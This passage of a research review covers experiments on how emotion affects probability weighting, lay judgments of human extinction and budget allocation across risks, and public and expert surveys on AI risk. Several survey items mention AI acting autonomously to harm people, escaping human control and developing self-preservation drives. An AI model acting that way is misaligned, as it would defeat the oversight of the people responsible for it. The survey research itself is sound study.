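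This is strong evidence against the kiss result, and it should lower confidence in the shock result too, since both come from the same paper and theory. But Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the paper. Hope and dread may also work differently. *An Affective Probability Weighting Function for Risky Choice with Nonmonetary Outcomes* (Fuławka and Pachur, 2022) describes the evidence for an effect as robust for negative feeling but scant and mixed for positive feeling. Worry about AI catastrophe is a negative feeling, so the experiments with unpleasant outcomes matter more here.

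### Side effects and bad smells

Comparing a shock with $20 is difficult to interpret because people may disagree about how bad a shock is. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, dealt with this by matching the outcomes separately for each person. Swiss students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of one side effect, and between pairs of lotteries in which their own prices replaced the side effects. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and then between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

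If the prices captured everything that mattered, each student should have made the same choice both times. In the first study, with 40 students, they switched 46% of the time. They picked the option with the smaller expected loss in 49% of choices when the outcomes were side effects and 61% when the outcomes were money.

A switching rate of 46% is close to the 50% that coin-flipping would produce, but Pachur and colleagues argue that the students weren't simply less consistent about side effects. When they sorted students by the strategy that best explained their choices, no more of them appeared to be guessing about side effects than about money. But the share who seemed to look only at which outcome was worse rose from 5% for money to 45% for side effects.

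*Money does not stink*, by von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020), tested choices that had real consequences. Sixty students sniffed eight unpleasant odours, including old socks and faeces, and put a price on smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles on odours and between matching gambles on money, knowing that the researchers would play out one of their decisions. The analysis covers the 48 students who minded the smells enough to give usable prices. They chose the gamble with the worse outcome but lower probability 72% of the time for money and 56% of the time for odours, which suggests that a low probability reassured them less when the outcome was a smell.

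Von Helversen and colleagues also tested whether the odour choices were just more random than the money choices. Randomness should pull every choice towards an even split. Instead, students avoided the worse smell more often than the larger loss of money in almost all the gambles, including those where most of them had already avoided the larger loss.

Two things limit this result. The study's money curve was unusually straight, while its estimated curve for odours looked much like the one other researchers usually find for money. Earlier experiments with real outcomes also disagree. According to von Helversen and colleagues, two studies that gave people real electric shocks found curves typical of money, though neither included a money condition. A study using shopping and leisure vouchers found a difference in the opposite direction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser found that the price people asked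 for accepting a shock did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance, but without a money condition, that study can't show that emotion was the reason.

### Weighting probability or ignoring it

Researchers disagree about how people are choosing when they show little sensitivity to probability. People may weigh probabilities on a flatter curve, as Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed. Or they may switch to a rule that ignores probability, such as minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Telling someone that a risk is 1% rather than 10% will have some effect if they weigh it on a flatter curve, but none if they follow minimax.

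Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, designed a test to distinguish probability weighting from minimax. They gave 82 students 44 pairs of drugs and 44 matching pairs of money losses, with probabilities from 0.3% to 98%. They mostly chose pairs in which the milder side effect was so much more likely that weighting and minimax would lead to opposite choices. Their weighting function had one parameter for sensitivity to probability and another for elevation, which raises the weight of all probabilities. Average sensitivity was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, which makes the curve for side effects flatter, while elevation was about three times as high for side effects. With these averages, chances of 1% and 10% get weights of about 0.15 and 0.37 for money, but 0.54 and 0.73 for side effects.

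Suter and colleagues tested which account best fitted each student's choices. When students chose between money losses, weighting fitted best for 95% of them and minimax for none. When they chose between side effects, weighting fitted best for 29% and minimax for 31%, while neither did better than guessing for the other 40%. So some people do seem to ignore probability altogether, but neither account explains the choices of the largest group.

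An average can also fail to describe anyone in the group. Suppose one of three people would pay $10 to avoid a harm whether its chance is 1% or 10%, and the other two would pay in proportion to the chance, $1 at 1% and $10 at 10%. The average payment rises from $4 to $10, as if everyone partly neglected probability, although only one person neglects it, and does so completely.

Pachur and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by hiding the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recording which ones 96 students clicked. In choices about money, students opened outcome and probability boxes about equally often, 5.6 and 5.5 times per choice. In choices about side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. The drop in attention to probability was modest, and a typical student still looked several times at the probabilities, which the minimax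 strategy ignores. Looking at a number doesn't mean using it, but the students were almost certainly aware of the odds.

Whether emotion causes the change is still uncertain. The psychologist Peter McGraw and colleagues suggested that people use probabilities less with side effects because side effects are described in words rather than numbers, which makes them harder to multiply by a probability. Suter and colleagues tested this by printing each student's own price next to the side effect, and the results barely changed. They also found that people were less sensitive to probability when money losses were more upsetting. But the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so their size could explain the difference.

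Fuławka and Pachur treat feeling as a matter of degree. In their model, sensitivity to probability is g^(a/m), where a is how bad the person says the outcome would feel and m is the top of the rating scale. If g is 0.3, an outcome rated 10 out of 10 gets a sensitivity of 0.3, but one rated 1 out of 10 gets about 0.89, which is close to using the probabilities as stated. The weighting curve's elevation rises with a. The model predicted choices better than ordinary probability weighting. In one set of choices involving a single side effect, the curve was nearly straight for the mildest side effects and almost flat for the worst.

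The results were different when each drug had two side effects with probabilities between 0.3% and 9.6%, which is more typical of real medicines. The curve was then almost flat for both mild and severe side effects. Stronger feeling mainly raised the curve, giving the worse outcome more weight whatever its probability. This agrees with the insurance studies Sunstein cites, in that people see little difference among small probabilities even without strong feeling, so emotion can do little to reduce their sensitivity.

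### Liking, disliking and worry

Participants in all these experiments knew the probability, and the experiments tested how much they used it. Feeling can also change how risky people think something is. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general feeling about it, so that a technology people dislike seems both riskier and less beneficial. Rating surveys found this inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, but they could not show whether changing one judgement would change the other.

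Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested that in 2000. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a text about only the risks or only the benefits, for example that the benefits of natural gas are limited, and rated both again.

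| What the text conveyed | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went as predicted. The exception was that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier, even though people accepted that its benefits were low. Efendic and colleagues report a correlation between changes in the two ratings of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, but these figures are based on 12 group results (three technologies times four texts) and don't describe individuals. The researchers also point out that the experiment does not show that feeling causes the link, because people might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

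Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it, and that the emotion then often drives what they do. In a study that Sunstein cites, participants stated the most they would pay for risky investments and how worried they felt about them. The probability of loss affected the prices they gave but had little effect on their worry. A survey of worry could therefore show probability neglect among people who would divide a budget sensibly.

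### Applying the results to AI

Participants in the side-effect experiments were given the probabilities, while people who think about AI risks have to estimate their own. Strong concern about AI can therefore come from a higher estimate or from giving more weight to a low one, and the two look the same from outside. A calm person with g = 0.7 who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% gives it a weight of 0.109. A frightened person with g = 0.4 who puts it at 1% gives it 0.111. Good evidence that the chance is 1% would reduce the first person's concern by about two thirds but would not change the second person's, because they already believe it. Experiments with stated probabilities are relevant only to the second person, while the affect heuristic is relevant to the first, since dislike of AI could have raised their estimate. But nobody in the replication judged AI, and the effect of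 an article about AI's medical uses on estimates of catastrophe might be much smaller than the effects found for nuclear power and preservatives.

The outcomes also differ, because a fever, a shock or a bad smell would happen to the participant, who can easily imagine it, while extinction would happen to everyone. Other experiments have directly studied the separate problems in how people judge extinction. AI scenarios may not evoke strong feeling at all. The Italian workers gave generative AI only a middling dread score, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings respond to how immediate a risk is, which would weaken the reaction to a distant one. But milder feelings may be enough to change how people use probability. Students in Suter and colleagues' experiment rated the side effects only slightly more upsetting than the matched money losses, at 6.3 against 5.7 out of 10.

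Most of the evidence also concerns probabilities of 1% or more. A 5% estimate of AI extinction falls within that range, and the results with unpleasant outcomes suggest that people who hold this estimate and are frightened by the prospect will give it more weight than 5% and won't react much if the estimate changes to 2%. The curve may not hold for a chance of one in a million. With g = 0.4, the formula gives such a chance a weight of about 0.004, nearly 4,000 times the probability. Yet when researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Sunstein also describes experiments in which people paid little or nothing for insurance when the probability of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. Some people also round tiny probabilities down to zero as a deliberate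 policy, which is different from neglecting probability. The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't show whether people will give the most improbable AI scenarios far too much weight or none.

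## Experiments on how people judge and prioritise human extinction

A few researchers have asked people directly about human extinction. They wanted to know how bad people think it would be compared with a lesser catastrophe, how likely it would have to be before people made it their first priority, and how well people divide money among several threats to survival. None of these experiments is specifically about AI, which comes up at most as one example of a possible cause.

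### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the step from peace to 99% dead as the greater loss. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might still have a very long future.

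In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this thought experiment on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They left the cause of the catastrophe open and lowered the smaller death toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classed people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

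Most participants saw one of five versions, assigned at random. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column shows the result for a separate sample of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
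| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80% die as when everyone does, and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to make people focus less on the victims, and more people then found extinction uniquely bad, although the sterility result in the US was not statistically significant. The zebra result could also be because people care about animals mainly as species and about humans mainly as individuals.

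Simple arithmetic shows how much neglect the plain answers imply. Suppose the loss of everyone alive today counts as 1, and F is the value someone puts on the rest of humanity's future, in the same unit. If humanity recovers, the 80% catastrophe is a loss of 0.8, while extinction is a loss of 1 + F. Going from the catastrophe to extinction therefore adds a loss of 0.2 + F, which is more than 0.8 whenever F is above 0.6. Anyone who values all future generations together even two thirds as much as the people now alive should therefore call extinction uniquely bad.

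This assumes that humanity recovers, which the plain version did not mention. If there is a chance q that the 80% catastrophe also destroys the future, the first step is a loss of 0.8 + qF and the second a loss of 0.2 + (1 − q)F. Once q reaches one half, the first loss is greater however valuable the future is. Participants learned from the reminder that recovery was possible, so part of its effect may come from this new information rather than from making them think about something they had overlooked.

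Some people may also reject the idea that losing future generations is a harm. In an essay he left unfinished in 2017, Parfit described optimists who think most lives are worth living but hold that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. People who are never born can't be worse off, so on this view losing future generations does no harm (F is zero) and the majority answer is correct. He also described pessimists, who think it is wrong to create new people because of the suffering in most lives. Concern with suffering matters even more for s-risks.

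Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But even with the reminder, only half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans found it uniquely bad. A clear majority did so only when they were told the future would be a utopia. In an earlier study by the same researchers, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

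The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the plain version. These participants weren't asked which difference between outcomes was greater. Some of them may have thought extinction better than surviving a catastrophe.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Parfit's comparison doesn't include probabilities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also covers how likely people think extinction is, in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though such estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become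 the very highest priority of governments and society, participants gave median answers of 30% in the first American study and 40% in China. About 71% of those Americans and 64% of the Chinese participants set this threshold above their own estimate of the chance of extinction.

A threshold of 30% can be reasonable for someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, though it sounds very high. With 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction over a century amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so such a person could reasonably put healthcare first. At 30%, the expected toll is 24 million a year, which is high enough for preventing extinction to compete seriously with healthcare for priority.

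Participants probably didn't reason like this. In the first American study, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risk "should be the very highest priority", but 71.4% of the same sample set a threshold above their estimate. At least a third must therefore have called extinction the top priority while also implying that it wasn't likely enough to be one. Some probably agreed because the statement sounded right and they didn't have to weigh it against other priorities.

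Coleman and colleagues then tried to move the threshold. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to come first. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The method adapts "unit asking", in which fundraisers ask what people would give to help one person before asking about a group. (*Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, which tested and extended the method for donations, describes itself as an "unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".)

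Even the lower figure is far too high if risks are judged by expected deaths and both are equally easy to reduce. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so the threshold for prioritising it should be about 8,000 times lower. Someone who would prioritise saving the city only if its destruction were certain should prioritise preventing extinction once its probability reaches about 0.0125%.

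The lower threshold didn't change priorities either. Participants compared preventing extinction with five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. If people set priorities based on whether extinction is likely enough, halving the threshold should have had a larger effect.

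Another experiment gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning, including an exercise about an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for. Most trainees passed the practice questions. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, against 12% in the untrained group, yet the two groups' priorities were nearly identical, at −0.69 and −0.68. Together with the city experiment, this suggests that people's priorities don't depend much on the probabilities they state. Another possible explanation, which seems weaker, is that the training made extinction seem less likely but also led participants to give more weight to the stakes, and the two effects cancelled out.

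The difference between Coleman and colleagues' two control groups casts doubt on their suggestion that these priorities may be relatively fixed. The untrained group averaged −0.68 and the group that had not considered the city averaged +0.54, although both were Americans from the same recruitment site, answering on the same scale within about two months of each other. This gap is far larger than any effect of the interventions. One possible reason for it is that the training study asked participants to estimate the probability before asking about their priorities, while the city study asked for the estimate afterwards.

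The 30% threshold is poor evidence that people are sensitive to probability. People asked what percentage would justify "the very highest priority" will tend to think of a substantial one, and few would volunteer 0.01% on a scale from 0 to 100. The threshold does suggest that participants thought probability ought to matter, since hardly anyone would name a figure if they thought it irrelevant, but it doesn't show how they would respond if the actual probability changed.

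Forcing people to rank issues makes it harder for them to give an easy answer. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But participants were split. The standard deviation of extinction's ranks was 2.7, compared with 2.3 if people had ranked it at random, so the answers must have bunched towards the top and bottom of the list, and the average describes few participants well.

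In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist draws on the journalist Bryan Walsh to argue that people treat such risks as unreal because nobody has ever experienced one. Availability may well reduce how often people think about extinction, but people who regarded it as unreal would be unlikely to give a median estimate of 5%. Fatalism doesn't explain much either, since 92% of participants in the first American study thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

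*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve bias. People who believe the world may end have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing that end. But the effect should be small for the estimates people gave here, since a steady risk of 5% per century reduces the expected value of a benefit 50 years away by only about 2.5%.

### Large numbers of victims

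Extinction is also the extreme case for scope insensitivity. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) compares our feeling for lives at risk to eyesight: we notice a faint light in a dark room but not in a bright one. Similarly, one endangered person moves us a great deal, but an 88th adds almost nothing to our concern for the first 87. Slovic contrasts this with two defensible ways of valuing lives: counting each life equally, or giving lives more weight as a group nears extinction, because the group itself is then at stake. Parfit's view resembles the second.

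*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports a British experiment in which 25 participants imagined they were ministers with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several projects to save people from flooding. They allocated an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but only about £7 per person for a group of more than 10,000. The budget limit exaggerates the contrast, because it capped spending on the large group at about £9 per person. But the average had already fallen to £721 per person for a group of 32, well before the limit mattered. In total, participants allocated only about 75% more to save those 32 people than to save one.

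That increase implies a b of about 0.16 in the earlier formula, where concern is proportional to p^a × N^b. If the same exponent held for much larger numbers, the death of all 8 billion people would seem only about four times as bad as the death of one million. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which covered only 25 people and some floods, but it shows how someone could find extinction terrible and still set nearly the same threshold for it as for the loss of a city.

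Participants also had their brains scanned while they read about people at risk. Their responses to threatened lives in Britain fell as the number of lives rose, while their responses to possible losses of money grew with the amount. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, likewise found a negative effect of the number of victims. Slovic calls such an outright decline "compassion collapse", which goes further than numbing.

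Other evidence is less consistent. Slovic relies partly on experiments from 1997 by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were, as if each life were worth less in the larger population. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies from that project with 4,799 participants. One replicated twice, but the other failed three times, with people preferring each time to save lives that made up a smaller share of those at risk. Whether numbing appears may therefore depend on how researchers present the comparison.

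Numbing can't fully explain the answers to Parfit's comparison, either. Someone who counted every present death equally and gave no weight to the future would also judge losing the first 80% of people to be worse than losing the last 20%. Neglecting future generations and being numb to large numbers are separate problems that produce the same answer in this comparison.

### Dividing a budget among several risks

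Even people who put extinction first must decide which threat to tackle. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the threats are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) illustrates this with two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The five-point improvement helps more because it more than doubles one of the chances, while the forty-point improvement only doubles the other.

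Suppose the chance of surviving risk X is 30% and the chance of surviving risk Y is 50%, and that spending a whole budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 40 percentage points.

| Share of budget on X | Survive X | Survive Y | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The two separate chances add up to 120% in every row, so someone who adds them instead of multiplying would rate all the rows equally. Elga and colleagues prove that the best allocation depends on a ratio they call complacency, which is the chance of surviving a risk divided by how much the full budget would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. If spending raises that ratio to match the next lowest, the money should then be shared between the two risks.

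In one set of experiments, 2,072 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three unnamed disasters in six problems. People gave more to risks that money could reduce more easily, as they should, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of the first experiment's choices, participants gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required, and gave the effect of spending about four fifths of the required weight. Averaging may make the allocations look more even than they were, since the average would look balanced if half of the participants put everything on one risk and half on another.

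Presenting the problem as raising the chance of survival, rather than reducing the chance of disaster, didn't help. Telling people the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival didn't help either. In that version, 59% of participants failed a check, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk, so that they don't have to compare individual projects.

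The disasters had no names or descriptions, so fear of a particular catastrophe can hardly explain why people responded too little to probability. But this mistake matters much less when the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 95% and 99%, adding half a percentage point to the lower one gives an overall chance of 94.55%, and adding it to the higher one gives 94.53%. The choice makes a large difference only for people who think at least one catastrophe is quite likely. The experiment also assumed that every dollar achieves the same, but in practice the first million spent on a neglected risk usually achieves more than the hundredth, so spreading money evenly may be sensible.

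### From questionnaires to real priorities

Americans in the ranking study rated extinction within a century 5.6 out of 7 for badness but put it sixth of eight. This suggests that people can consider a catastrophe terrible and still give it a lower priority than its expected harm would justify. None of the three research teams measured dread, so they can't tell whether frightened participants gave extinction more priority than calm ones, or whether some participants ranked it low because they preferred not to think about it.

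Participants also didn't have to give anything up to back their answers. In one study the median American wanted 11% of the world's income spent on reducing extinction risk, which would be more than $10 trillion a year, but nobody had to choose which taxes to raise or which hospitals to close. Voters facing those choices might want much less. Officials who allocate real budgets may or may not multiply probabilities better than paid volunteers from a recruitment site, and Elga and colleagues want the experiment repeated with policymakers.

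Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, which is the most important gap for AI. Their examples included advanced AI, nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, so a participant who answered 5% might have attributed almost all of that risk to nuclear war. They finished collecting data in March 2024, and people who have since used much more capable AI systems may give different answers about AI, even if they still count deaths and neglect the future in the same way.

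## Polls of the public and surveys of AI experts

In classic studies comparing lay people with specialists, the public was afraid and the experts were calm, most clearly about nuclear power. The same pattern appears when people say how they feel about AI in general. It holds much less well for particular harms, and it also depends on which experts are surveyed.

### What Americans reported in 2026

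When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern since Pew first asked this question in 2021 came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. The concerned share went from 38% to 52% in that period and has hardly changed since.

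In late September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 1% can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" do this, so the figure measures attention, not how likely people think the threat is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

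Worry about survival doesn't seem to have displaced worry about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, so we can't tell which they would put first. Pessimism about jobs is also common outside the United States, as *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found across 37 countries.

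Some of this concern probably follows the news. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that 69% of Americans had followed stories about AI companies calling for slower development. The "new high" is weak evidence of a trend, because the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, and the poll had a margin of error of 3 points.

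### Pew's paired surveys

None of those polls included experts. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, asking both groups many of the same questions. The table combines those results with figures from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study.

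| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
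| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public is much more worried than AI experts about AI in general and about its effect on jobs. The two groups are about equally worried about bias, and experts are slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Pew did not include extinction among the specific concerns it compared, so these surveys don't show whether the gap is wider for the most dreaded outcome.

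More experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years (39%) than were highly concerned about it (25%), so their calm doesn't simply reflect a belief that jobs are safe. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of all adults. Knowing more can evidently raise a person's estimate of a harm without making them worry about it. Experts may also worry less because 76% of them thought AI would benefit them personally. If so, they are calm partly because they expect the harm to fall on other people, and Slovic's point about fairness applies to them as well as to the public.

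Pew Research Center found that men were more positive about AI than women among both the public and AI experts, and that the difference was larger among experts. Of the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Expert women were much more worried than expert men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but the two groups were similarly worried about job loss.

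Most of the experts were men, but this explains very little of their optimism. Among the experts, 11% of men and 24% of women were more concerned than excited, so the share in a panel with equal numbers of each would have been about 17.5% instead of 15%. Among men in the general public, the share was 46%, nearly twice that of expert women.

### Do experts discount risk?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* looks most closely at why the two groups differ. It reports a survey of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios for how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. On scales from −100 to 100, the public rated AI's risk at 34.7 and its benefit at −5.2 on average, while the experts rated them at 19.3 and 15.3.

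The researchers then used each person's average risk and benefit ratings to predict their overall verdict on AI. An extra point of perceived risk lowered the predicted verdict by 0.361 points among the public but by only 0.195 among experts. An extra point of perceived benefit raised it by 0.703 points among the public and 0.623 among experts. Benefits therefore counted about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for experts.

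It's tempting to conclude that experts like AI more because they shrug off its risks. The published equations don't bear this out. For the average member of the public, the prediction is

−3.6 − 0.361 × 34.7 + 0.703 × (−5.2) = −19.8

which is almost exactly the average verdict the public gave. Putting the same ratings into the experts' equation gives

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) = −20.1

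The German public rated AI differently from the experts, whose rating was −4.0, entirely because the two groups disagreed about how risky and how useful it was. Weighing risk and benefit as the experts did would not have made the public like AI any better, because the experts' equation has a lower baseline.

Those ratings may still reflect a good deal of feeling. People who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. The affect heuristic predicts this inverse relation, and Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes both groups as using it. The public may rely on the heuristic more heavily, or experts may know more separate facts about each scenario.

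The classic pattern reappears in the scenarios most likely to inspire dread. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, while the experts thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the public's likelihood ratings bunched together much more than the experts' did. When one group avoids extreme answers, it will give higher ratings to anything the other group thinks very unlikely. Petrova notes that the data date from early 2023, just after the first rush of news about chatbots.

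### Who counts as an expert

In the German study, 62 of the 119 experts described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, rather than as experts or authorities. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, whose subjects included business, policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering. A survey of people who build large AI models might produce quite different results from either.

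AI experts can differ more among themselves than they do from the public. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Among experts employed by companies, the share was 39%. Researchers who join companies probably trusted them more to begin with, so working there may not have changed their minds.

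O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world and found a similar division. Those at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O’Donovan's group, who are social scientists who study technology, hold a third view. They think the debate gives too much attention to speculative future risks, and they want policymakers to concentrate on harms that people already face.

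Many experts also don't fit the description "calm". In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. The public was more often sceptical or had no clear view.

Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause catastrophes, are the most worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, has put the chance of an existential threat to humanity from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average on each of the survey's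 nine statements is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Field also tested whether experts knew the ideas behind concern about catastrophic risks, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

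Concern may lead to familiarity rather than the other way around, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it and learn its vocabulary than people who think the worry is silly. The correlation was also only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People can hold the idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

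In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment was the only part of the study that could have shown cause and effect, and it gives little support to the ignorance explanation. But it was a weak test, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them.

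Self-selection makes all of these results harder to interpret. Field concedes that people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer his survey and sceptics less likely. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025), who leads a series of surveys for the research group AI Impacts, describes asking people who declined the 2024 edition why. Only 12 replied, but two of them had declined because they expected such research to encourage advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of systemic problems. If sceptics like these stay away, a survey will make the field look more worried than it is. Non-response can also have the opposite effect. In the 2023 edition, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than others to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

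### Asking for a probability

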